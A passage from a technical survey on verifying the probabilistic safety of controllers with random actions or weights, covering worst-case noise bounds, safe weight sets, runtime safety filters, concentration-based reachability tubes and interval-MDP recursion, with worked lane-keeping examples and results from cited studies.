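| Limit on the action noise | Coverage | Action fixed first, 1 step | Action fixed first, 10 steps | Action may depend on w, 1 step | Action may depend on w, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.60 | 0.9545 | 0.943 | 0.56 | 0.931 | 0.49 |
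| ±0.72 | 0.9836 | 0.958 | 0.65 | 0.933 | 0.50 |
| ±0.90 | 0.9973 | 0.931 | 0.49 | 0.864 | 0.23 |
| ±1.20 | 0.9999 | 0.773 | 0.08 | 0.547 | 0.002 |

A wider limit leaves less probability outside the set but allows a larger worst-case disturbance. For the first bound, the best limit is near ±0.72. About 1.6 percentage points of the failure bound then come from the probability outside the set, and 2.6 come from assuming that the noise is always at its limit. The total of 4.2 percent is still about 15 times the true failure probability.

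For the second bound, the best limit is near ±0.67, which gives 0.9375 per step. Splitting the margin between two independent noises gives the same figure, because the vehicle is safe for every action in the set exactly when the plant noise stays within the remaining margin.

The first bound assumes that a and w are independent, which matters once the bound is tuned. Under the most harmful dependence between them, the true one-step safety probability is 0.9365, so the tuned bound of 0.958 would be false. The subtraction rule with a limit of ±0.9 gives 0.864 for one step, which matches the multiplication rule to three decimal places. For ten steps it gives 0.21 instead of 0.23, provided that the plant noise is independent across steps.

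The loss is much smaller when most of the randomness comes from the plant. Suppose the action noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the plant noise 0.497, which keeps the total standard deviation at 0.5. If the action noise is limited to three standard deviations, ±0.15, and the action is fixed before the plant noise is drawn, the one-step failure bound is about 0.65 percent, compared with a true value of 0.27 percent. Widening the limit to ±0.18 lowers the bound to 0.47 percent and gives a ten-step safety bound of 0.954, close to the true value of 0.973.

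A wide safety margin can also make the method good enough. If the original lane were twice as wide, a limit of ±1.3 would bound the failure probability at about 0.0025 percent per step. This bound is thousands of times the true value of about two in a billion, but it would still satisfy a requirement of 99.9 percent safety over ten steps.

In both examples, the vehicle resets at each step. In systems that do not reset, the loss also grows with the horizon, because a worst-case disturbance can push in the same direction at every step.

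### Safe sets of weights

A BNN controller can treat its random weights in the same way. Lechner and colleagues do this for plants without noise, where only the weights are random. They note that a BNN with normally distributed weights has unbounded outputs, so it typically has some probability of taking an unsafe action. Their method therefore looks for a set of weights within which the controller is always safe.

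The set is a box that allows each weight to differ from its mean by at most ε. To prove safety, the method searches for an invariant, a set of states with three properties:

- it contains every starting state;
- it contains no unsafe state;
- from any state in it, every weight vector in the box leads to another state in it.

By induction, a system that starts in the invariant never leaves it, so the guarantee has no time limit.

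A second neural network, with fixed weights, represents the invariant by giving non-negative outputs to the states inside it. A solver looks for violations of the three properties, and the second network trains on any counterexamples the solver finds. This repeats until the solver proves that none exist or time runs out. The method then tries a larger ε, starting from the previous invariant.

For networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, Lechner and colleagues write the range of possible inputs to each layer as inequalities in ε, so the solver doesn't have to test weight vectors one by one. They prove that these inequalities are exact, meaning that every solution corresponds to some weight vector in the box. This works because each neuron has its own incoming weights, so the neurons in a layer can take any combination of values within their ranges. The encoding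 therefore adds no conservatism beyond what comes from considering the worst weights.

They tested an unstable linear system, an inverted pendulum with piecewise linear dynamics, and a task in which an agent moves sideways to avoid an approaching intruder. For each, they trained one controller with random weights only after the hidden layer and another with random weights in every layer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the layer sizes, assuming independent normal weights and including biases.

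| Controller | Largest verified range, in standard deviations | Search time | Random parameters | Probability that one draw is in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, output weights | ±2 | 760 s | 17 | 0.45 |
| Linear system, all weights | ±0.5 | 96 s | 65 | 8 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Pendulum, output weights | ±2 | 40 s | 17 | 0.45 |
| Pendulum, all weights | ±1.5 | 877 s | 65 | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Collision avoidance, output weights | ±2 | 154 s | 51 | 0.09 |
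| Collision avoidance, all weights | ±1.5 | 225 s | 115 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |

These results required both retraining on counterexamples and an initial set of states labelled by simulation. Without the simulated states, the search failed for both collision avoidance controllers. Without retraining, it succeeded for only one of the six controllers. A failed search doesn't show that a controller is unsafe, and Lechner and colleagues leave methods for proving a controller unsafe to future work.

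The coverages are far too low for the multiplication argument to give a useful bound. Even at 0.45 per step, the bound over ten steps would be under 0.0004. The coverages are low because all the weights have to be within their ranges at once, even though each one is quite likely to be within its own. Lechner and colleagues avoid this by changing the controller so that it rejects any weights outside the box. The coverage is then exactly 1, and the guarantee holds for every run.

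For the linear system with 65 random parameters, redrawing the whole weight vector until every weight falls within its range would take about 10²⁷ attempts per accepted draw. If the weights are independent, the controller can instead redraw each weight separately, which takes fewer than three attempts per weight on average and produces the same distribution.

Limiting the weights changes the controller. A limit of ±2 standard deviations on a normally distributed weight reduces its standard deviation by only 12 percent, but a limit of ±0.5 reduces it by 72 percent, so rejection then removes most of the uncertainty that the posterior was meant to represent. The guarantee also doesn't cover how well the modified controller performs its task.

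### What unbounded plant noise changes

Lechner and colleagues suggest random plant dynamics as future work. Adding normally distributed plant noise to their setting breaks the invariant, because a large enough disturbance can push the system out of a bounded set from any state in it. No restriction on the weights can prevent this.

For a bounded safe set, the probability of staying safe forever is then zero. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) mentions additive Gaussian noise as an example of this. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives a simple case in which x′ = u + w, where w is standard normal and the system is safe while |x| is below 1. Even with the best action, which is always u = 0, the system fails with a probability of more than 30 percent at every step.

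The lane example fails more slowly, but its safety probability still falls below one half after about 257 steps. Even without action noise, it does so after about 3,900 steps. A guarantee for this system therefore needs a finite horizon and must include the plant noise in the probability.

We can keep the worst-case treatment of the weights but average over the noises. In the earlier version of the example with a random gain, x′ = (1 − θ)x + a + w, where θ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Suppose the controller rejects gains outside 0.8 to 1.2. In the worst case, the vehicle is at the edge of the lane and the gain is at either limit, so the mean of the next state is 0.3 or −0.3. Averaging over both noises then gives a one-step safety probability of 0.9916 and a ten-step lower bound of 0.92. The true ten-step probability is at least 0.96. The bound needs no coverage factor because the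 controller never uses a gain outside the range.

The other option is to put the plant noise in a bounded set too, and account at every step for the probability that the set contains the noise. Wicker and colleagues truncate plant noise in a similar way.

If the plant noise really is bounded, safety without a time limit becomes possible again. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) assume that the dynamics are continuous and that the safe set is bounded and contains its boundary. They also assume that the noise at each step is drawn independently from one distribution with a bounded range, and that every neighbourhood of every value in that range has positive probability. They prove that the system then has a positive probability of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe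 set contains a robust invariant set, one that the system cannot leave under any noise value in the range.

In the lane example, suppose we truncate the action noise to ±0.9 and the plant noise to ±0.6. The next state is then always within ±1.5, so the vehicle stays safe forever. If the plant noise can reach ±0.7, the next state can reach ±1.6 from any state. The vehicle leaves the lane in fewer than one step in 10,000, but its probability of staying safe forever is zero. Establishing any positive safety probability over an infinite horizon therefore requires a worst-case analysis. Over ten steps, however, the second system is almost perfectly safe, which a worst-case analysis would not show.

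### When the loss is worth accepting

The main benefit of a worst-case bound is that it doesn't require knowing the distribution of the action noise within its limits. If the controller clips the noise to ±0.9, the coverage is 1 for any such distribution. The vehicle is then safe with probability at least 0.933 per step, or 0.50 over ten steps, as long as the plant noise is independent of the action noise. If a faulty random number generator always returned 0.9, the per-step probability would equal this bound. Averaging over the intended normal distribution gives 0.973, which is too high for the faulty controller.

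The version that lets the action depend on the plant noise also covers hidden dependence, such as a shared random seed. With clipping, it gives bounds of 0.866 per step and 0.24 over ten steps. These bounds are low, but they hold however the controller's randomness and the plant noise are related, as long as the plant noise is independent across steps.

Robust invariant sets likewise depend only on the range of the noise. Wu and colleagues use this property when the disturbance's distribution is unknown and only samples are available. They first compute a robust invariant set within the safe set, then use the samples to certify that the system reaches this invariant set safely within a finite time with at least a chosen probability. The system stays safe forever once it arrives, so the combined guarantee has no time limit, though it holds with a stated confidence because it relies on samples.

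A bounded set also makes it possible to rule out unsafe actions completely. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (2019) considers policies that sample only from a set of safe actions, so an unsafe action has probability zero. According to the paper, when the safe set has a complicated shape, it can be hard to construct a distribution on it that requires little computation both to sample from and to evaluate.

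Finally, treating random actions as a bounded disturbance lets engineers reuse tools for deterministic systems. One such tool is set-based reachability, which computes a set containing every state the system could reach. Marzari and colleagues find it attractive because its guarantees hold uniformly over regions of states. Its main difficulty is that the computed set can be too large to prove or refute the property. This makes the analysis more conservative than assuming the worst action already does.

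The combined loss can leave no usable result. In a physical example with bounded disturbances from *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025), a worst-case method finds no safety controller, while a method that uses information about the noise distribution finds one that satisfies the safety constraints with high probability. There should be a good reason for discarding a trustworthy distribution, and the distribution of a controller's own sampling is usually trustworthy.

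### Checking each action after it is drawn

An alternative is to let the policy sample freely, then check the action before the plant carries it out. The action is then a known value, so the check needs neither the distribution of the action noise nor a set that contains the action with known probability. This is especially useful for diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of actions by repeatedly refining random noise. Their action distributions can have many separate peaks and no convenient formula.

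Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, built such a safety filter for robots working near people. The system converts each sequence of actions the policy samples into a planned path. A thousand times a second, the filter considers a plan that follows this path briefly and then brakes to a stop along it. It computes all the space that the robot and any nearby person or object could occupy during the plan.

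If the plan meets the safety requirement, the robot carries out the next piece of it. Otherwise, it follows the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check. Safety follows by induction because the robot starts in a safe state and already has a verified way to stop whenever it begins a new piece of a plan. Depending on the task, the requirement either forbids contact unless the robot has stopped or limits the energy of an impact.

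The filter removes the action noise from the avoid half of the reach-avoid problem. It treats the remaining uncertainty, in how the surroundings move and how accurately the robot measures and follows its path, as a worst-case disturbance. The action noise still affects whether the robot completes its task, so a reach-avoid bound must use the filtered policy, including any time lost to braking. However, the bound only has to cover the probability of reaching the goal in time.

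Römer and colleagues tested the filter on three physical tasks: sorting blocks beside a person, taking blocks from a moving hand, and feeding. They ran 30 trials for each of four combinations of policy and task. Without the filter, the robot completed the task in 79 percent of trials, but it violated the safety requirement in every trial and was in an unsafe state 56 percent of the time on average. With the filter, it completed the task in 80 percent of trials and had no violations. Alone, 120 trials without a violation show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the violation probability is below about 2.5 percent, so the stronger guarantee depends on the proof and its assumptions.

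Those assumptions have to hold while the robot is running:

- measurement errors, sensor delays and tracking errors stay within known limits;
- people and objects stay within assumed limits on speed and acceleration;
- a verified stopping manoeuvre is always available;
- each check finishes in time.

The last requirement was easy to meet in these experiments, because a check took 0.20 milliseconds on average and the filter had one millisecond for each. The need for a stopping manoeuvre is a greater restriction on other systems. A robot arm can stop and remain safe, but an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air and would need a different fallback.

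How the filter intervenes also affects performance. Another common type of filter, based on control barrier functions, replaces an unsafe action with the closest one that meets a safety condition. In the sorting task, the robot completed 43 percent of trials with this filter, compared with 80 percent with the braking filter. Römer and colleagues attribute the difference to the robot leaving its intended path and reaching situations absent from the policy's training data.

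Choosing among several samples can avoid some of these corrections. In *Certify, Then Select*, Moroncelli and Roveda (2026) draw several action sequences from an unchanged diffusion policy, check each against a safety condition, and execute the certified one that a learned model ranks highest. In nearly every setting they tested, this method completed the task within the safety constraints more often than a filter that edits the policy's output. They also found that a one-step check can approve actions that lead to dead ends, and that estimating whether the policy can continue safely removes most of these dead ends.

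Drawing more samples doesn't guarantee that one will pass. If each passes independently with probability 0.3, eight samples leave a 6 percent chance that none does. A system that must always be safe therefore needs a fallback.

A check can limit the risk of each step, but it cannot guarantee safety when plant noise is unbounded. Suppose the controller in the lane example replaces any action noise beyond ±0.57 with zero, which affects about 6 percent of draws. If the plant noise is independent of the action, then for every remaining value the vehicle is safe with probability at least 0.99 per step, or 0.90 over ten steps. Without the check, the best bound with the action fixed first was 0.65. The tighter limit no longer loses coverage, because the controller replaces values outside it before they affect the plant.

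## Bounding how far noise pushes the system from its noise-free path

Independent random noise rarely keeps pushing the system in one direction the way a worst-case disturbance can, so much of it cancels over a run. The separation strategy uses this cancellation to bound how far the noisy system can drift from a copy that has no random noise.

### Enlarging the reachable set or shrinking the safe one

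The strategy first appeared for continuous time, in Jafarpour, Liu and Chen's *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024). Liu and colleagues then adapted it to systems that move in steps. Write the noisy system as

Xₖ₊₁ = f(Xₖ, dₖ) + wₖ,

where wₖ is random noise and dₖ is an input known only to lie in a bounded set. The noise-free path starts in the same state and receives the same inputs, so xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, dₖ). The method has two steps:

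- compute a set that contains every state the noise-free system can reach at step k;
- find a radius rₖ that the distance between Xₖ and xₖ exceeds with probability at most δ.

Enlarging the set by rₖ in every direction gives a set that contains the noisy state with probability at least 1 − δ. The first step is a deterministic problem, so any existing tool for such problems works.

It is often easier to prove safety by shrinking the safe set, removing every point within rₖ of its edge. *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* calls this set erosion. If all noise-free paths stay in the shrunken set, and the noisy run stays within rₖ of its noise-free path at every step, the noisy run is safe. The same argument works for reaching a goal. If every noise-free path enters a goal set shrunk by rₖ, and until then stays more than rₖ away from the unsafe set, the reach-avoid probability is at least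 1 − δ.

For a system with feedback, f must include the controller, so that the noise-free copy also reacts to its own state. Feedback then keeps the noisy and noise-free runs close together. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) explains that the radius depends mainly on how strongly the closed loop pulls neighbouring paths together.

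### The radius at one time

Liu and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that f is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that one noise-free step makes the distance between two states at most L times as large. The second is that the noise is sub-Gaussian with scale σ. This means that it has mean zero and that, for every unit vector ℓ and every number λ,

E[ exp(λ⟨ℓ, w⟩) ] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2),

where ⟨ℓ, w⟩ is the component of w in the direction ℓ. The tails are then no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Normal noise qualifies, as does any bounded noise with mean zero.

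With n state variables, the radius at step k is

rₖ = √( Ψₖ · (ε₁n + ε₂ ln(1/δ)) ),  where  Ψₖ = σ²(1 + L² + L⁴ + … + L²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾).

The sum equals (1 − L²ᵏ)/(1 − L²) if L is not 1, and k if it is. Noise that entered j steps ago has since grown by a factor of at most Lʲ, and the squares of independent contributions add. In one dimension, the constants are ε₁ = 2 ln 2 and ε₂ = 2. In higher dimensions, *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) uses ε₁ = ln(1/(1 − ε²))/ε² and ε₂ = 2/ε², for any ε between 0 and 1.

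An older approach bounds the average squared distance by nΨₖ. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c, so the distance stays within a radius of √(nΨₖ/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. Reducing δ from one in a thousand to one in a million makes this radius about 32 times as large, but increases the one-dimensional radius of Liu and colleagues by only 38 percent.

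Without further assumptions, no formula can improve the dependence on δ and n, because linear systems already show this growth. The radius can still be far too large for a particular nonlinear system, since L is the largest factor by which the system stretches distances anywhere. With L = 1, the square root of Ψ is 10σ after 100 steps. With L = 1.05, it is about 411σ, even if the system stretches distances only in a region it rarely visits.

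### Averaging over directions

The proof tracks the difference v = X − x. At each step, applying f multiplies the length of v by at most L, and then new noise is added. For a linear system, one can bound the moment generating function E[exp(λ⟨ℓ, v⟩)] separately in each direction ℓ. This method fails for nonlinear systems because the average of many noisy runs usually differs from the noise-free path, so v can drift in some direction.

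Liu and colleagues therefore average the exponential over all directions:

Φ(v) = average over all unit vectors ℓ of exp(λ⟨ℓ, v⟩).

The expected value of Φ(v) is the averaged moment generating function. In one dimension there are only two directions, and Φ(v) is cosh(λv). Three properties make it useful:

- Φ depends only on the length of v;
- Φ increases with that length;
- adding independent sub-Gaussian noise multiplies the expected value of Φ by at most exp(λ²σ²/2).

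Suppose L = 1. The function f cannot lengthen v, so it cannot increase Φ. Only the noise can, and since Φ(0) = 1, the expected value after k steps is at most exp(λ²σ²k/2). In one dimension, applying Markov's inequality to Φ instead of the squared distance gives

Pr[ |v| ≥ r ] ≤ exp(λ²σ²k/2) / cosh(λr) ≤ 2 exp(λ²σ²k/2 − λr).

The best choice, λ = r/(σ²k), turns the right-hand side into 2 exp(−r²/(2σ²k)). Setting this equal to δ and solving for r gives the radius. For any other positive L, we divide the state at step k by Lᵏ, apply the same argument, and multiply the result by Lᵏ.

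### From one time to a whole run

Bounding the deviation at each time separately is not enough for safety, because the small probabilities of exceeding the radius accumulate over a run. The simplest fix is to use the union bound, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(N/δ) for a horizon of N steps. The resulting radii form a probabilistic tube that contains the whole noisy run with probability at least 1 − δ.

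Liu and colleagues (2025) avoid the extra ln N when L = 1. They multiply Φ at step k by exp(λ²σ²(N − k)/2), the most that the remaining noise can contribute. This product never increases on average, so Doob's inequality limits the probability that it ever exceeds a given level. The bound for the whole run is then the radius that the earlier formula gives for the final step alone. For N = 100 and δ = 0.001 in one dimension, the union bound gives a tube 27 percent wider at the final step.

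This method works badly when L is below 1 and the horizon is long. With L = 0.9, σ = 0.3 and N = 100, it gives a radius in the tens of thousands after the first step. The printed formula also lacks a factor of 1/L. After one step, the deviation is just the noise, which has scale σ, but the formula uses Lσ, which is too small when L is below 1.

For such systems, they split the horizon into short windows, use the single-time bound at the ends and a short tube in between, and combine the pieces with the union bound. In their calculations, the best window was one step (the plain union bound) for L = 0.99 and 19 steps for L = 0.9999. The missing factor does not invalidate this version, because its derivation has enough slack to absorb it.

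In continuous time, a union bound over every instant is impossible, so the second method is essential. *Concentration of Stochastic System Trajectories with Time-varying Contraction Conditions* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends both kinds of bound to continuous-time systems whose paths converge at a rate that changes over time.

### Two places for the action noise

Suppose the policy outputs μ(x) + a, where the action noise a enters the plant through a matrix B. The engineer can treat Ba as random noise or as a bounded input.

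Ba can be treated as random noise and added to w. If a has mean zero and is independent of w, the squared scales add, as variances do for independent Gaussians, so σ² is at most ‖B‖²σₐ² + σ_w², where ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B can lengthen a vector. If a and w may depend on each other within a step, but not on the past, the scales themselves add, giving σ = ‖B‖σₐ + σ_w.

If a is treated as a bounded input, it becomes part of d and enlarges the noise-free reachable set. The coverage argument must then account for values of a outside the chosen limits, unless the controller never uses them.

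Suppose a system starts at 0 and follows x′ = 0.9x + a, where a is normal with standard deviation 0.3. If a is only known to stay within ±0.9, the worst case is a = 0.9 at every step, which drives the state towards 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.0. If the draws are independent, the state's long-run standard deviation is 0.3/√(1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.69, so three standard deviations are about 2.1. The formula of Liu and colleagues gives 2.5 for the same probability because it must hold for every sub-Gaussian distribution with that scale.

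The bounds of 2.1 and 2.5 each apply at a single time. For the state to stay within the bound for all 100 steps with probability 0.9973, the union bound gives a radius of 3.3. The ±0.9 limit would hold for all 100 steps with a probability of only 0.76. Widening it to hold with probability 0.9973, under the same general assumptions, raises the worst case to 14.2.

The gap between the worst-case total and the random scale widens as L approaches 1. In the long run, worst-case contributions add up to 1/(1 − L) times the noise limit, while the random scale grows only to σ/√(1 − L²). At L = 1, neither levels off, and Liu and colleagues compare worst-case growth proportional to σk with random growth proportional to σ√k.

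If we add plant noise with standard deviation 0.4 and treat both noises as random and independent, σ is 0.5 and the single-time radius is 4.2. If they may depend on each other, σ is 0.7 and the radius is 5.8. Treating the action noise as a bounded input gives a radius of 12.3, with 9.0 from the input and 3.3 from the plant noise.

The smaller figures apply only when the noise is drawn anew at every step. If a comes from network weights that the controller draws once and keeps, the state approaches 10a, which has a standard deviation of 3.0. Three standard deviations are then 9.0, so the worst-case figure is not pessimistic in this case.

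In the lane example, the controller cancels the old state, so L = 0 and only the latest noise matters. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.5 gives an upper bound of 2.2 percent on the failure probability per step. The resulting lower bound on the probability of staying safe for ten steps is 0.78, while the true value is 0.973. Treating the unmodified controller's action noise as worst-case gives a bound of 0.65 at best.

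### Clipped, multimodal and multiplied noise

The proof requires only that, given the present state, the noise has mean zero and a scale of at most σ, so its distribution can differ between states. Clipping can violate the mean-zero condition. Suppose the lane controller's steering is limited to ±1 and the vehicle is at x = 1, so the mean command is −1. Clipping removes any noise that would push the command below −1 but keeps noise that raises it. The average next state is therefore 0.12, although the noise-free path goes to 0.

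Replacing f(x) with the average next state from x corrects the mean. For normal action noise, the remaining scatter has a scale of at most 0.3, because clipping never moves two values further apart. The replacement also requires recalculating L. Where the steering is at its limit, it no longer responds to the offset, and L rises from 0 to about 0.95 at the edge of the lane. Over ten steps, the formula then gives no positive lower bound on safety.

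Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini (2025) try to recover some of this loss in *Probabilistic Reachable Set Estimation for Saturated Systems with Unbounded Additive Disturbances*, for linear plants that are stable even without control. They show that the clipped system always behaves like a mixture of the controlled and uncontrolled systems. Since clipping is often rare, they use a contraction rate between those of the two systems. In an example with two state variables and a 20 percent violation probability, this reduces the area of the long-run set by 91 percent.

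However, their proof has a gap. It bounds the error outside the no-clipping region using the overall average squared error, but the average outside that region is larger. Noise with rare but very large shocks could break the bound. In their example, the noise is normally distributed, clipping is very unlikely, and the simulated averages agree with the tighter bound.

Multimodal noise can satisfy every assumption and still give a useless result. If the robot in front of the pillar steers by −1 or +1 with equal probability, the noise has mean zero and scale 1. But the noise-free path follows the average action straight into the pillar, so no eroded safe set can contain it. It is better to treat the choice of side as an input with two possible values, and only the scatter around each value as noise. If the policy keeps to the same side for the whole manoeuvre, this gives two noise-free paths,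 one past each side of the pillar.

If the noise multiplies the state, as the random gain does in the lane example, its scale has no fixed limit. A single σ is possible only over a bounded range of states, and it must be the largest noise scale in that range.

Moussa, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise*, instead update the noise scale at each step with a term that depends on the mean state. The multiplier must be bounded and independent of the present state and the additive noise. One version uses the worst-case multiplier when carrying earlier uncertainty forward. The other averages over the multiplier, but allows heavier tails and has larger constants. The required probability determines which version gives the smaller set.

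### How the bounds performed

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested the single-time radius on a linear system with two state variables, L = 0.93 and normal noise of variance 0.2, over 15 steps with δ = 0.001. They plotted the tubes without stating their sizes, so the table gives radii at step 15 calculated from the formulas.

| Method | Radius at step 15 |
|---|---|
| Exact value for normal noise | 4.3 |
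| Averaged moment generating function, 2025 constants with the best ε | 5.2 |
| Averaged moment generating function, as used in 2024 | 6.4 |
| Worst-case analysis | 26 |
| Markov's inequality | 51 |

All 5,000 simulated runs stayed within the 2024 radius. This is weak evidence that the radius is tight, because the true probability of exceeding it at step 15 is only about one in seven million. A larger experiment with ten million runs per setting showed that the squared radius grows in proportion to ln(1/δ) and n.

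The first nonlinear test used a model of prices and quantities in a market. With δ = 0.001 and five steps, the radius is about 0.02, for prices around 8. The second test used a fixed-wing drone following a line for 200 steps with δ = 0.0001, with bounded wind as an input and a Gaussian disturbance as noise. All 2,000 simulated drone runs stayed inside the tube, but the tube is not fully proved because the Lipschitz constants came from simulation.

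*Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* tested bounds for whole runs on x′ = 0.99x + w, with noise variance 0.001. For δ = 0.001, the formula gives a radius of 1.03 over 100 steps and 1.13 over 200, while worst-case analysis gives 9.9 and 13.9. The failure bounds were close to the results of three million simulations and much tighter than those from Cosner and colleagues' earlier method. In a second test, a simulated unicycle had to avoid obstacles for up to 500 steps with δ = 0.0001. A barrier-function tool proved the noise-free system safe on the eroded set, and none of 20,000 noisy runs hit an obstacle.

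The 2025 experiments included a continuous-time unicycle with horizons of 2 and 5 time units and δ = 0.001. Every noise-free path stayed in the eroded safe set, and all 5,000 noisy runs avoided the obstacles. The other system was a chain of three masses joined by springs. Its controller repeatedly plans ahead within the eroded safe set. With a radius from Markov's inequality, the controller found no feasible plan for any δ below 0.04. With the new radius, it found feasible plans at δ = 0.002, and all 3,000 simulated runs met the constraints.

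Liu and colleagues report ε = 1/16 for both 2025 experiments. This value suits the 2024 constants, but it would give ε₂ = 512 in the 2025 formula, so they probably used the older constants. If so, a better choice of ε would make the tubes even narrower.

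## Backward recursion over a partitioned state space

The distance bounds describe all the noise by a single scale σ, so they are of little use when a policy has several distinct modes. The backward recursion can instead use the actual probability of landing in each part of the state space. A computer can't store a value for every state, so the recursion divides the state space into finitely many cells and computes one bound per cell.

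### From cells to probability intervals

States in the same cell have different probabilities of moving to another cell. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes two ways to handle this. A finite MDP assigns each transition a single probability, while an interval MDP assigns it a lower and an upper probability. With single probabilities, the engineer has to separately calculate the error from merging states and add it at the end. According to *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025), adding the error separately gives more conservative guarantees than building it into the model as intervals.

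To calculate the intervals, the method divides the possible noise values into pieces of known probability. For each piece, it computes a set containing every state the system could reach from the starting cell. If this set lies entirely inside a target cell, the piece's probability counts towards both the lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving to that cell. If the set only partly overlaps the target cell, the piece's probability counts towards only the upper bound.

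Robust value iteration is the backward recursion with an opponent who picks the transition probabilities at each step. They must lie within the intervals and sum to one. Let F_k(q) be the bound on the probability of failing within k steps from cell q. Any cell that overlaps the unsafe set has the value 1, and all others start with F₀ = 0. Then

F_k(q) = max over allowed probabilities t of Σ t(q′) F_{k−1}(q′).

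Finding the maximum takes little computation. Each target cell first receives its lower probability. The remaining probability goes to the cell with the highest failure bound until that cell reaches its upper probability, then to the next highest, and so on. The true probabilities from any state in q are among the opponent's options, so by induction F_k(q) is at least the true failure probability from every state in q. For a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, the opponent minimises instead, and only cells entirely inside the goal count as success.

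In the lane example, one cell is enough because the next state doesn't depend on the present offset. More cells help if the controller removes only half the offset, so that x′ = 0.5x + a + w. With the whole lane as one cell, the one-step failure probability ranges from 0.0027 at the middle to 0.067 at the edge. The opponent can use the edge value at every step, so the ten-step safety bound is 0.50. With three equal cells, only the outer two have failure probabilities as high as 0.067. In the middle cell, the failure probability is at most 0.0064, and at every step the opponent must respect the lower bound on the probability of moving there. The safety bound for a start in the middle cell is then 0.71, while the true probability is about 0.92.

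Intervals also allow behaviour that the real system can't show. In an example from Gracia and Lahijanian, the noise has five equally likely pieces, and the largest noise values always lead to one of two neighbouring cells, so the system lands in one of the two with probability at least 1/5. But neither cell is guaranteed on its own, so each has a lower probability bound of zero, and the opponent can avoid both.

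One remedy is to assign the probability of 1/5 to the pair of cells and let the opponent choose between them. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that, with the same cells and noise pieces, this set-valued model gives tighter guarantees than intervals do. It also needs no linear programming.

### Random plants with deterministic networks

*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) applies a set-valued recursion of this kind to aircraft collision avoidance. Its networks advise a pilot to climb, descend or do nothing, and are loosely based on a real family of warning systems. Each network is deterministic, but its advice can differ between states in the same cell. A neural network verification tool therefore finds every action the network could output in the cell, and the recursion uses the worst of them.

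The plant is random, with finitely many outcomes for each action. The other aircraft is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or keep its vertical speed. After an instruction to change or limit the climb or descent, the pilot's aircraft accelerates in the wrong direction 20 percent of the time. For each outcome, the recursion assigns the outcome's full probability to the worst cell the aircraft could reach.

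This overestimates the risk because it uses the worst action in each cell and the worst next cell for each outcome. To reduce the first error, Katz and colleagues split cells where the network could choose more than one action. To reduce the second, they split cells where the possible next cells have very different failure bounds. They tested this on a simpler version of the problem, where the other aircraft always starts with a descent of 90 feet per second. The bounds are on the probability of a near collision, starting 40 seconds before the aircraft come close horizontally.

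| Where cells are split | Number of cells | Computing time | Failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the action is ambiguous | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Also where next-cell bounds differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| The same, with a threshold of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Also where the actions' bounds differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

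Almost all the improvement came from reducing the second error. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have needed 236 million cells.

For the full problem, the bound over all starting states at 40 seconds was 0.0605, which took about ten days to compute on nine processor cores. The worst case was a steep descent by both aircraft. When both start in level flight, the bound was 0.0473. The bounds fairly closely followed the results of 1,000 simulations from each of various starting points. They depend on the assumption about pilots, which Katz and colleagues call conservative.

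*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) allows the plant to be nondeterministic as well as random. An action can have several possible effects, each with its own probability distribution over next states, and an opponent chooses among them. The network is again deterministic, the state variables are integers, and there is no time limit.

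Their cells come from linear inequalities such as x + y ≤ 1. States that satisfy the same inequalities belong to the same cell. At first, the only condition is the one that defines the unsafe states. The program computes the highest failure probability in this coarse model, and if it is within the required limit, the policy is safe. Otherwise, the program collects paths to failure, starting with the most likely, until their total probability exceeds the limit. It then checks whether:

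- the real plant could follow each path;
- the network would choose the actions on each path;
- all the paths could begin in one and the same state.

If a check fails, the program adds inequalities that separate the states it had wrongly treated as alike, then starts again. If every check passes, the policy exceeds the limit. The method can therefore prove both lower and upper bounds on the failure probability.

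Vinzent and colleagues tested the program on 32 combinations of policy and planning task, with 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory for each. It finished 16. For a small network that stacks four blocks, it took 18 seconds to show that the failure probability is between 0.37 and 0.41. For a larger network on the same task, it took about two hours and gave bounds of 0.17 and 0.19. In ten of the 16 finished cases, the policy fails with probability at least 0.95. In all four cases of a transport task, the program ran out of time or memory with bounds of 0.1 and 1.

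Analysing the paths was often the slowest part, since some cases had more than 10,000. General-purpose model checkers did much worse, finishing only one case between them.

### A random policy in a deterministic plant

Bacci and Parker instead put the intervals on the policy's action probabilities. Their network scores each of a few actions, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For each cell, an optimisation program finds the lowest and highest possible score of each action. The upper end of an action's probability interval is then calculated from its highest score and the lowest scores of the others.

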